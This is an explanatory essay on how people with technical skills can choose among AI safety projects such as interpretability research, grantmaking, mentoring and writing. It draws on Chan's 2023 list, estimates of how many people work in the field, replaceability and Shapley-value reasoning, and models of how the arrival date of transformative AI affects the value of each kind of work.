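# Choosing between interpretability, field-building, funding work and writing: how people with technical skills can rank AI safety projects outside a full-time research job

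## The choice and the people who face it

AI safety is work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It includes technical research and policy, as well as the funding and training that support them. People who can do machine-learning research or engineering often think first of a full-time research job, but they can also train newcomers, advise donors, write for the public, campaign for regulation or run an organisation, and some of this work can be done alongside another job. Their time is limited, and there is no common unit for comparing a published paper with a good grant or a well-trained colleague, so they have to choose using rough estimates.

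In September 2023, Lawrence Chan listed nine projects, in three groups, that he would consider if he were not a researcher at ARC Evals (*What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals*, Chan 2023). ARC Evals, now METR, assessed whether cutting-edge AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Chan worked there on safety standards for AI companies and was reasonably sure that this was one of the most useful things he could do. The table gives each project with one of his doubts about it.

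| Group | Project | What it would involve | One of Chan's doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Ambitious mechanistic interpretability | Explaining most of what the most capable models do, starting from their smallest parts | Is the goal possible at all? |
| Technical research | Late-stage project management and paper writing | Turning promising half-finished results into papers | Will the problem fix itself as researchers get more practice? |
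| Technical research | Concrete projects and research agendas | Writing lists of problems that new researchers can take up | Can anyone but the best researchers in an area do this well? |
| Grantmaking | Open Philanthropy's bottleneck | Joining the largest funder's grant staff, or designing projects that can absorb more money | Does the funder lack staff, or is it saving on purpose? |
| Grantmaking | Other funders' bottleneck | Raising money, persuading a neighbouring funder, or donating | How much philanthropic money would take an interest? |
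| Grantmaking | Chairing the Long-Term Future Fund | Running a fund that makes small grants to independent researchers | Can the fund raise significant money in the long run? |
| Community building | Bringing in senior academics and engineers | Holding workshops, or winning over colleagues while doing a PhD | Are a few senior people worth more than many junior ones? |
| Community building | Extending mentorship for young researchers | Mentoring, and setting up internships that lead to jobs | How bad is the shortage from an employer's point of view? |
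| Community building | Writing blog posts | Clearing up points that confuse other researchers | Will the intended readers read them? |

The list is unsorted, and Chan calls it incomplete. He spent about eight hours on the post, had thought about each project for at least a few hours, and warned that he was probably wrong about many of the facts. He wrote for people with skills like his own and left out most discussion of personal fit, meaning how productive a particular person would be at a kind of work compared with others who might do it. He said technical research was his own most likely path, partly because he enjoyed it and had done reasonably well at it, but those reasons are specific to him.

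### The beliefs behind the list

Chan set out five beliefs that had guided his selection, and a reader who rejects one of them should expect a different list.

He believes the safety of advanced AI is among the most important things to work on, so all nine projects aim at it. He also believes that technical research is crucial, but that governance, grantmaking and community building are valuable too, and that people who do them well deserve more credit than they get. Without this belief, six of the nine projects would look like second choices.

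The third is a high discount rate on current funding, meaning that a dollar spent on AI safety now does considerably more good than one spent some years later. Interest in the field had surged without a matching rise in money, which put the existing funders in an unusually strong position. Chan expected that position to weaken as governments and new donors arrived. He also thought that later work builds on early work, and his timelines (his probability distribution over when AI capable of civilisation-scale change will arrive) were relatively short. The case for the grantmaking projects depends heavily on this belief, because a funder that spends slowly does little harm if money will be just as useful in five years.

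Fourth, Chan thought the field should become sturdier and prepare for more shocks like the previous year's collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become a major donor. He suggested new organisations, credentials that outsiders can recognise, broader outreach and more independent grantmakers.

The fifth belief is about career security. Junior researchers who worry about their next contract tend to choose safe options over useful ones, and Chan admitted that such worries had often affected him. He added in a footnote that it is wrong to persuade people to drop out or change careers by promising them support and then to withdraw it.

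Chan then tried some of his own list. He left ARC Evals about six weeks after posting it, worked on interpretability, helped to finish papers, and organised an interpretability workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2024. In August 2024 he went back to METR. Around the end of that year, he reviewed the post and judged that leaving had been a mistake in hindsight, even if it had made sense given what he knew at the time. He thought that his interpretability ideas had not been very good and that he had undervalued what he could do with METR's resources. So many people came to the workshop that some couldn't enter the room because of the fire code, but he wasn't sure how much it had done for AI safety. If he could rewrite the list, he would replace recruiting senior academics with policy work through government AI safety institutes, and general blogging with posts that teach the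 field's shared knowledge.

This is one person's assessment of his own work, and nobody can observe what he would have produced had he stayed. Still, it shows a gap in the original list, which compares nine projects with each other but hardly compares them with a tenth option, doing more with the job he already had.

### What each kind of work consists of

*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists fourteen ways to contribute, including technical research, policy, journalism and assisting a busy executive. It notes that people can help without a technical background. Like Chan's post, it does not rank the options. Most of those relevant to people with technical skills fall under a few headings.

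Technical research means choosing a question about AI systems, running experiments or working out theory, and writing up the result so that others can use it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and computations that produce it. In a typical small project, a researcher picks one behaviour of one model, proposes which parts cause it, and alters those parts to check. Other researchers test what a model can do without examining its internals, as ARC Evals did.

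Field-building is work that increases the number, skill or coordination of people in AI safety. Some field-builders run courses and fellowships, organise workshops or recruit. A mentor might meet a newcomer every week, help them pick a question they can answer, and be the first to read their results. Field-building overlaps with research. Chan credits much of interpretability's popularity to the lists of open problems and the teaching material that researchers such as Neel Nanda wrote for beginners. He thinks writing such a list requires, at minimum, the experience of roughly one conference-level research project and a review of a related area.

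Grantmakers find, judge, shape and recommend projects for charitable funding. Much of this work involves reading applications, talking to people who know the applicant, working out what could go wrong and proposing an amount. Some grantmakers instead decide what the field lacks and look for someone to build it. Donors supply the money, and a donor who chooses a well-paid job to give more away is said to be "earning to give".

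Public writing includes explanations for other researchers, the kind Chan had in mind, as well as journalism and essays for voters or officials. Advocates press for a particular change in law or company behaviour, for example by briefing legislators or organising protests. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a guest at a San Francisco picnic who had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI's offices and was planning actions at the US Capitol. Running an organisation is less visible and involves hiring staff, signing contracts, managing the budget and deciding what the group will stop doing. Founders do all of this before they know whether the group will survive.

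### Spare hours or a new job

Someone with a job elsewhere and five to ten free hours a week sees the same list differently from someone who could change jobs. Over a 48-week working year, those hours total 240 to 480. A full-time post of 40 hours a week gives 1,920, so the part-timer has an eighth to a quarter of the time, usually in evenings and at weekends.

How well work can be done in short sessions therefore matters a great deal. Chan's post took eight hours, about a week of a part-timer's hours, and people later told him that it had helped them think about their own careers. He said that before returning to technical research he would spend at least two weeks deciding what was most worth studying. At 40 hours a week, two weeks is 80 hours, which would take a part-timer two to four months before the first experiment. Mentoring one person, donating and helping with a write-up also fit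 into spare hours. Some grant evaluation does too, since Chan has worked part-time as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund alongside his research job. Joining a large funder's staff or doing a PhD does not fit into spare hours.

Someone who can change jobs can choose from the whole list but has more to lose. Matthew Khoriaty, another guest at the picnic, told Marketplace that he had turned down an Amazon engineering job at nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship with the AI safety nonprofit Pivotal at a third of the pay. The difference is about $130,000 before tax, at an annual rate. For the move to benefit AI safety, his fellowship has to contribute more than what he would have done with the Amazon salary and his free evenings, which might have included donating much of that $130,000. Because the fellowship is temporary, he also takes on the career risk in Chan's fifth belief.

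### The field in 2023 and in 2026

Chan chose his projects for the field in 2023, when few funders controlled the money. He estimated that Open Philanthropy gave $100 million to $150 million a year to longtermist causes (those concerned with humanity's long-run future), and guessed that perhaps $50 million of that went to technical safety. That $50 million is about half a percent of the roughly $10 billion he believed the funder could draw on. One person, Ajeya Cotra, evaluated all of its technical safety grants. The next funders he named were much smaller, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund giving about $20 million a year and the Long-Term Future Fund $5 million to $10 million. These figures are an insider's approximations, and Chan noted that Open Philanthropy made significant grants that it did not publish.

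By 2026 Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving and had a team for technical safety grants, and a few dozen grantmakers worldwide were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Marketplace reported in October 2026 that fears of losing control of AI had recently become a subject of national discussion in the United States. Chan's categories are still useful, but his judgements about which gaps were widest are three years old.

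### How many people work in AI safety

Estimates of how many people work on reducing AI risk run from a few hundred to several thousand, and much of the spread comes from whom they include. Hilton (2023), in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, estimated that about 400 people worked directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. Hilton thought that another 800 or so worked in complementary roles, which would triple the total, but was highly uncertain about that figure.

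The most detailed later count is in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from his estimates of 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese searched for organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, and then, as he told a reader, made an intuitive guess for each. Readers found both overcounting and undercounting. One research group appeared twice, and an employee of a Cambridge centre listed at 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. An academic pointed out that many researchers work on safety at institutions that don't use the label, and expected such omissions to outweigh the overcounting.

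McAleese's figures for past years rose between versions, partly because the new version gives every organisation its present headcount from the day it was founded. This inflates the early years but doesn't affect the latest one, which weakens another reader's inference from the rise that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. The academic's objection still stands, and 1,100 is probably better read as a count of people at known AI safety organisations than as the size of the field.

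Broader definitions give larger estimates of how many people work on AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, "only a few thousand people" work on the most important challenges from AI, a category wider than the risk of losing control of it. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in reply to a reader that he was fairly confident the number working on misalignment alone (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) was in the thousands rather than tens of thousands. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates, which were still unpublished. The figure is smaller for AI companies alone. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated the companies' safety staff and suggested that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

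For someone choosing between kinds of work, the number of people doing each kind matters more than the total, and the data on it are poor. In McAleese's tables, the organisations under interpretability account for 122 of 645 technical full-time equivalents, but 40 of those are at Anthropic, whose whole safety staff he counted under that heading. Advocacy groups add up to 79. The tables have no category for grantmaking. They list Open Philanthropy as a research organisation with 15 people, and MATS, a programme that trains new researchers, under technical research with 20.

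## Estimating the difference one person makes

A headcount shows how many people already do a kind of work. Someone deciding whether to join them needs to know how much one more person would add. The usual name for this is counterfactual impact:

counterfactual impact = value of what happens if you act − value of what happens if you do not

The second term includes what other people would do without you. Nobody can observe that, so every figure for counterfactual impact is an estimate.

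### Average and marginal value

The value a newcomer adds to a field is called the marginal value. The average value, which is everything the field achieves divided by the number of people in it, is usually too high an estimate of this because the people already there have taken the most valuable tasks.

The gap between a person's average and marginal impact can be large. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, written by a former doctor, starts from an average of about 70 lives saved over a career in the United Kingdom. He then fitted a curve to data from many countries to estimate the effect of going from 300 to 301 doctors per 100,000 people. The extra doctor prevents the loss of about 5 years of healthy life (DALYs) to illness or early death each year. Over 40 years that is 200 DALYs, or about seven lives at 30 DALYs each. Countries with many doctors also tend to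 be rich, and controlling for wealth, education and similar factors halved the estimate and left it statistically insignificant. After allowing for nurses and other staff, and for the fixed number of places at medical schools, he guessed one or two lives.

When one doctor left clinical practice, his colleagues took over his most important work and dropped the least important tasks they had planned. AI safety is far smaller than medicine, so returns may fall less steeply as more people join, but the tenth person on a popular problem still probably gets a task that the first nine passed over.

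Marginal value can also exceed the average. A group that needs three engineers to run its experiments gains little from the first two and much from the third. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) argues that marginal reasoning about charity rests on an assumption about the size of benefits that is false in many contexts.

Time spent on one project can't be spent on another, so the estimate also has to subtract the value of the next-best use of that time. The former doctor estimated that his first year of practice saved about 0.1 lives, while the half of his £10,000 in donations that went to global health charities saved about 1.6. Each option should be discounted to the extent that someone else would otherwise do the same thing, but it is easy to apply this discount only to the job on offer.

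### A post and a grant

Suppose your work in a post would have a value of 1. Without you, there is a 30% chance that the post would stay empty, in which case you add the full 1, and a 70% chance that the employer would hire someone 85% as good, in which case you add 0.15.

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.405

So you add about two fifths of what you appear to produce. If the post is worth 100 units and your next-best project would add 30, the gain from taking the post is 40.5 − 30 = 10.5 units. The result depends heavily on the chance that the post would otherwise stay vacant. At 10%, the share you add falls to 0.235, and at 60% it rises to 0.66. This is why the claim that unfilled grantmaking posts leave money idle matters so much to people considering those posts.

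A grant works similarly. Suppose there is a 60% chance that another funder would pay for the project later, and that the delay would reduce its value by 20%.

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52

This figure includes only the project's value. In the 60% case, your grant also frees the other funder's money, an effect grantmakers call "funging" because one donor's money replaces another's. If that funder then buys something half as valuable for the same sum, this adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, for a total of 0.82. If the next-best use of your own money was also worth 0.5, the net gain is 0.32.

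### Replaceability in career advice

Career advisers have argued about numbers like the 70% and the 85% for more than a decade, under the name "replaceability". An early 80,000 Hours article, *The replaceability effect*, asked whether someone could take a harmful but well-paid banking job in order to give away half the salary. Many people want such jobs, so a substitute would do much the same harm and probably donate very little. The article concluded that taking the job does some harm, but less than it seems to. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, argued that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference, and that this is often the dominant consideration in career choice.

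The replaceability argument also implies that a strong applicant to a charity adds little. Kuhn objected in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms don't have a fixed number of jobs. The trading firm Jane Street, for instance, hired everyone it could find who met its standard, so one more qualified applicant meant one more employee. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that firms raise their standards as more good people enter finance, which offsets part of the new arrival's effect.

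80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) tried to estimate how many extra jobs one entrant creates. In the textbook model an additional worker lowers wages very slightly. Employers respond by creating jobs, while some other workers leave for different fields. If the two responses are equally strong, the entrant creates half a job. The post's tentative estimates were:

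- close to zero where the number of places is fixed, as in medical school
- under 0.5 in banking and consultancy, where people can easily move elsewhere
- perhaps 0.5 to 1 in charities, whose workers have a strong preference for staying
- close to 1 in very specialised posts, such as those at the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found it hard to recruit.

These are deductions from a model, and according to the post, economists have few measurements for single industries. By the same reasoning, an AI safety fellowship with 30 funded places resembles the medical school case, and a senior research job that has been open for a year resembles the GiveWell case.

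In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd withdrew much of 80,000 Hours' early message about replaceability. He still thought that a person's true impact is smaller than their direct impact, but nobody knew how much smaller. An employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary, its first choice may be much better than its second, and the person who misses out can do something useful elsewhere. He also rejected using replaceability to excuse harm, since most non-consequentialist moral theories hold that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it anyway. Todd apologised because the simple version of the argument might have discouraged people from taking jobs at high-impact organisations, including his own. He advised asking the employer what it would do without you.

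The size of the gap between the first- and second-choice candidates is an empirical question. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) argued that it depends on how ability is distributed among applicants. The runner-up among 200 people will be nearly as good as the winner if abilities cluster, but may be far behind if a few people are many times as productive as the rest.

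### Chains of displaced people

If you take a job, the person who would otherwise have had it goes elsewhere and may displace a third person. *The replaceability effect* mentioned this chain but set it aside, arguing that the effects are small in a field as competitive as banking. Todd's master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), had already treated the chain as the main flaw in comparing yourself with one replacement.

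*Replaceability with differing priorities* expresses the chain as the sum of the differences at each post. Suppose you would produce 100 units in a post and Ana, the runner-up, would produce 85. If you take it, Ana moves to a second post and produces 60 units, where Chidi would have produced 50. Chidi then produces 20 in a third post that would otherwise have stayed empty. Comparing you with Ana gives 15 units, but the whole chain gives 15 + 10 + 20 = 45. Replacing 0.15 with 0.45 in the calculation for the post raises your share from 0.405 to 0.615.

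The largest term here comes from the post left empty at the end of the chain, and *Replaceability with differing priorities* suggests that such a step may often outweigh the rest of the sum. If Ana leaves AI safety for an unrelated job, the chain stops and the estimate stays at the original 0.405. The job you turned down starts a chain too, because your absence leaves a place open there. Few applicants can trace these chains beyond the first step, but they can ask whether the likely runner-up would stay in the field.

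### When several people are each necessary

Several people's counterfactual impacts also can't simply be added together. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* imagines a donor, Victoria, who gives $1 million to effective animal charities. Her donation depended on both Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, and the charity evaluator that recommended the charities. If any one of the three had been missing, the charities would not have received the money, so each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million. Their combined impact is also $1 million, so adding the three figures would overstate it. Similarly, a funder, a mentor and a newcomer may each correctly count the same paper in their annual reports, but adding up those reports would count it three times.

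Double counting can also lead to bad decisions. In *Shapley values* (2019), the forecaster Nuño Sempere describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of value. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P fails if either donor withdraws. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has a counterfactual impact of 10. Donors who each try to maximize their own counterfactual impact will therefore choose P, producing 15 units in total instead of 20.

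As a remedy, Sempere proposes the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. A participant's Shapley value is the average amount they add on joining, taken across every order in which the participants could join. Project P has two such orders.

| Order of joining | Alice adds | Bob adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, then Bob | 0 | 15 |
| Bob, then Alice | 15 | 0 |
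| Average (Shapley value) | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The Shapley values are 10 each under Q and R, so donors who maximise them choose the better pair. The EA Forum's *Shapley values* entry notes that these values always add up to the total, and that people who contribute the same amount receive equal credit.

The method also handles cases where counterfactual impacts add up to less than the total value. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, but Shapley values give each of them half the credit. Sempere applies this to hiring, with a post worth 100 units and applicants who would otherwise be idle. With one applicant, the organisation and the applicant get 50 each. With two equally good applicants, the organisation gets 66.7 and each applicant 16.7, although the counterfactual impact of either applicant is now zero. With three, the figures are 75 and 8.3.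 The organisation that creates an easily filled post therefore gets most of the credit for it.

### Objections to the Shapley value

Writers disagree strongly about whether to estimate one person's impact by dividing credit among everyone who contributed. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value, which divides credit this way, "indisputably correct" for cooperative work, while *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) says the philosopher Derek Parfit settled the matter against sharing credit in 1984.

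In Parfit's example, you and three other people can together save a hundred lives, but the mission fails if any of you stays away. You could instead save fifty other people alone. An equal share of the hundred is 25, so someone who maximises their share leaves to save the fifty, and the hundred die. Counterfactual reasoning gives the right answer, because joining saves fifty more lives than leaving.

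Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, replies that the Shapley value differs from an equal share because it accounts for what you could do alone. You add 100 in the quarter of possible orders where you join last, and 50 in the rest. The average is 62.5, which is more than the 50 you would get by leaving.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised an objection that is harder to answer. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to project P. Alice can now complete P and produce 15 units, or fund Q and produce 10. Her Shapley value is 7.5 for P and 10 for Q, so following it leads her to choose Q, which produces less. Ord proposed treating Bob's payment as fixed and using Shapley values only for choices that are still open. Sempere worries that this rewards anyone who commits early to a favourite cause in order to pull in other people's money. That worry is reasonable for donors who deal with each other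 every year, but it gives Alice little reason to give up 5 units if she will never meet Bob again.

Sempere also lists problems he sees in the method himself. Someone who calls a volunteer about a project gets as much credit as someone who shares the cost and labour equally, provided the call was necessary. Groups can also gain credit by splitting up. If two organisations are both necessary for a result worth 30 units, each gets 15, but if one splits into two necessary parts, those parts get 20 in total. By then, he was somewhat less enthusiastic about the method than in his first post.

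A reader commenting on the 2026 essay usefully distinguishes dividing credit from deciding what to do. Shapley values are a sensible way for a funder to divide credit among three groups that all report the same paper. A person choosing how to spend next year's hours should use the counterfactual, as long as they account for how others will respond. For example, if Alice can persuade Bob to fund R while she funds Q, the conversation adds 20 − 15 = 5 units, so counterfactual reasoning alone is enough to justify it.

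### A product for ranking projects

To compare projects as different as a paper and a grant, multiply five estimates:

score = hours × output per hour × share that would not otherwise happen × share that arrives in time × value of the output if it arrives

The table applies this to two invented projects.

| Factor | Meaning | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Time available in a year | 300 | 300 |
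| Output per hour | Finished pieces of work, at this person's level of skill | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Share that would not otherwise happen | The 0.405 or 0.52 of the earlier examples | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Share that arrives in time | The part finished early enough to affect transformative AI | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Value if it arrives | Units per finished piece, on one scale for all projects | 3 | 5 |
| Score | | 6.48 | 6.30 |

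Both projects use the same 300 hours, so the difference between their scores already accounts for the next-best use of that time. Project A scores 0.18 units higher, but the inputs are too rough for that difference to be meaningful. If the share that would not otherwise happen is 0.3 instead of 0.4, A's score falls to 4.86. The value row is the hardest to fill in because people who disagree about what makes AI dangerous will give estimates that differ by large factors.

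The product has no separate term for harm. A misleading article or a grant to a careless group can leave the field worse off, and a low positive score does not reflect that. Someone who sees a real chance of harm should estimate it separately and subtract it from the product.

It also leaves out learning. A failed project scores zero even if it teaches a person that they are bad at research, or gives them skills they use for ten years. For someone early in a career, that learning may be worth more than the output. It also omits the effects of people displaced from the work and money freed for other uses, unless the person adjusts the third factor for them.

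Errors in the factors tend to be correlated. Someone who is keen on a project will probably be optimistic about its speed, originality, timing and importance, and overestimating each of those by 25% makes the score about 2.4 times what it should be. The true values can also be correlated. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, a project is certain to arrive in time and is worth 10 units. In the other, it has a 20% chance of arriving in time and is worth 2. Multiplying the averages gives 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, but the correct expected value is 5.2. If the project is instead worth 2 in the first future and 10 in the second, the correct expected value is 2. When timing and value both depend on the same uncertain future, it is safer to score the project in each future and then average the scores.

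Ranking projects also introduces a bias. Sempere points out that anyone who optimises a measure of impact also selects for the gap between the measure and what they care about. The project at the top of a long list is therefore likely to have too high a score, especially if its estimates are mostly guesses.

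## How the arrival date of transformative AI changes the ranking

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and the date affects how much of a project's output will be ready in time. It also affects how much good that output can do. An hour spent on AI safety might achieve more if AI arrives while few people are working on the problem, or if others have years to build on the work.

Toby Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written for the Global Priorities Project in 2014. Existential risks are those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The reason he gives for waiting is "nearsightedness", meaning that people see distant threats poorly. Someone who spends ten years on one way of making AI safe may learn at the end that the approach was wrong, that others would have done the work anyway, or that regulation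 mattered more. This favours leaving narrow technical research until the threat is closer.

Four other effects favour starting early. "Course setting" is work that changes the direction of everyone else's effort, such as discovering that a field is training the wrong kind of specialist. Each year of delay wastes another year of that effort. "Self-improvement" covers lasting gains in ability or influence, such as a degree or a better-run organisation, which bring benefits for longer if they come sooner. "Growth" means using labour now to obtain more labour later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an early hour of recruitment might well yield a hundred later hours, but warned that rapid growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. "Serial depth" matters for work whose stages must follow one another. Deep research may need an early start because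 adding people near the end can't make up for lost years. Ord was least certain about serial depth, since the business examples he knew had lead times of at most a couple of years.

He concluded that recruitment, strategy and building up flexible resources such as money should mostly come first, and specialised research later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or gives the subject academic standing.

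Those magnitudes depend on the forecasts of the time. In the survey Ord used, the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher gave the same chance by 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. With five years left, recruitment has little time to compound, and researchers can study systems that probably resemble the dangerous ones. Ord expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from movement building to flexible resources and then to specialist technical work, so if AI arrives much earlier, the shift to technical work comes sooner.

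### A paper and a mentoring programme

The expected value of a project is a sum over the possible arrival dates:

value = sum of (probability of the date × leverage × benefit delivered by then)

Leverage is how much a given effort would achieve if AI did arrive on that date, leaving aside how likely the date is.

Suppose that over the next six months you have time either to write a paper or to set up a mentoring programme that other people will then run. The paper appears after six months and is worth 1 unit. The programme is worth nothing for two years, while its participants are learning, and 1 unit a year after that. Transformative AI arrives in either two years or six, and anything delivered after it arrives counts for nothing.

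| Project | Units delivered if AI arrives in two years | Units delivered if AI arrives in six years |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1 | 1 |
| Programme | 0 | 4 |

Let p be the probability of early arrival. With equal leverage at both dates, the programme is worth 4 × (1 − p) and the paper is worth 1, so the programme is better if p is below 75%. If leverage is three times as high under early arrival, the paper is worth 3p + (1 − p), and the programme is better only if p is below 50%. In general, if early leverage is L times late leverage, the threshold is 3 / (3 + L).

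If the later date is four years away instead of six, the programme delivers only 2 units, and the thresholds fall to 50% with equal leverage and 25% with threefold leverage. These figures are for a programme you can hand over. If you have to keep running it, its net output is lower by the papers you could have written in that time.

### How leverage changes with the date

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill question the common assumption that early arrival deserves extra weight in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026. They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They conclude that, for people trying to prevent AI from taking control of the world, leverage is probably highest if full automation arrives in two to ten years. Direct work has most leverage towards the shorter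 end of that range, and funding towards the longer end.

The difference comes from how quickly people can use each resource. A researcher who already knows the field can start today, but tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well before the end of 2027, because building new organisations and training new staff takes time. A slower transition might also give donors more time to pay for AI researchers that humans still control.

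Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. To adjust for this, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of avoiding each of four further obstacles and multiplied the four chances together. Each chance assumes that no takeover happens and that the world has avoided the obstacles in the rows above.

| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
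|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Power going to enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| People reflecting well on their values and striking bargains with those who disagree | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

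The 2035 future is worth about 1.3 times as much as the 2027 one on Taylor's figures and 1.5 times as much on MacAskill's, hence their range of 30% to 50%. Someone who could lower the chance of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore have more leverage in the 2027 world only if they could lower it there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can do this, but are less convinced that funders can.

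The inputs are weak. Taylor and MacAskill say that the risk of extreme power concentration is the main thing that lowers the value of early arrival, but most of the gap in their figures comes from the last two obstacles, although the row on values partly reflects milder concentrations of power. They also say that they could easily have put the 2027 future ahead if they had made the estimates on a different day. The adjustment only modestly affects the paper and the programme. If the threefold leverage counts only the reduction in risk, dividing it by 1.3 to 1.5 leaves about 2 to 2.3, which raises the programme's threshold from 50% to between 57% and 60%.

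Some work aims to improve the future if AI does not take over, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. For this work, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour focusing on scenarios where transformative AI arrives more than ten years from now, because AI takeover is less likely in those scenarios and the work is therefore more likely to matter.

### Why early scenarios may deserve more weight

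People who are now at school will have time to work on AI safety if transformative AI arrives in 2045, but if it arrives in 2028, almost all the work will come from people who are already available. Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a partial reply to Ord's essay. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total resources spent on it, so the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to that total.

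He compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"), using estimates from a few colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Their median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant if it arrived soon, and that the problem would receive ten times the resources if it arrived later.

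0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Direct work aimed at the soon scenario was therefore about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought that scenario much less likely. Cotton-Barratt's other model counts only the further work that today's work attracts. It replaces the last two factors with a single ratio of 3, because the later problem had already received three times as much work as the soon problem. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. Individual answers varied enough to reverse the conclusion, and estimates of the resource ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30.

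Since 2015, forecasts of arrival have moved much earlier. Someone who now thinks the two periods equally likely would get 15 from the direct model and 3 from the growth model, so even the growth model would favour the earlier period. But the other ratios are guesses about a much smaller field, so the size of these results means little.

*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post from the newsletter Multiplier, applies similar reasoning to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. The post weights each period by the share of important decisions about AI expected to fall in it, using rough figures endorsed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. Going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. Taking the degree gives up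 the first 15 but scores 1.4 × 45 = 63 for the next two periods, so it comes out slightly ahead.

The post then gives the years before 2029 three times the leverage of 2029–2036, and later years a third. After rescaling to 100%, the four weights become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. Starting work now scores 87 and the degree about 60, which reverses the decision. The example of the paper and the programme uses the same multiplier of three, which has little evidence behind it. It comes from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and the post warns that it may be totally wrong.

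### What a growing field does to the value of early years

Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, argued that delay often reduces a career's impact less than people think. Forecasters on the site Metaculus then put a 41% chance on artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving after January 2029, about six years away, and a 9% chance on its having already arrived by the site's definition. If work counts only before AGI arrives, a six-year delay keeps 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value, so it is worth it if it slightly more than doubles your later impact. Lawsen, a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, added that PhD students also produce research, and that a person's fit with a particular PhD matters more than the forecast. Tristan Cook replied that shorter forecasts should still raise how good that fit must be for a PhD to make sense.

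Benjamin Todd objected that the calculation treats all work before arrival as equally valuable. He thought the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and would probably still be growing by 10% to 20% when the danger came. Recruiting people a year earlier would then be worth 10% to 20% more, and a year of labour now would be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one in ten years' time. Growth of 10% or 20% a year compounds to a factor of 2.6 or 6.2 over ten years, so the top of his range requires faster growth in the early years. McAleese's rough counts for 2022 and 2025 do imply growth of about 40% a year.

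A 20% annual discount reduces the programme's 4 units, which arrive between the third and sixth years, to about 2, while the paper loses less than a tenth of its value. With equal leverage, the threshold drops from 75% to about 54%.

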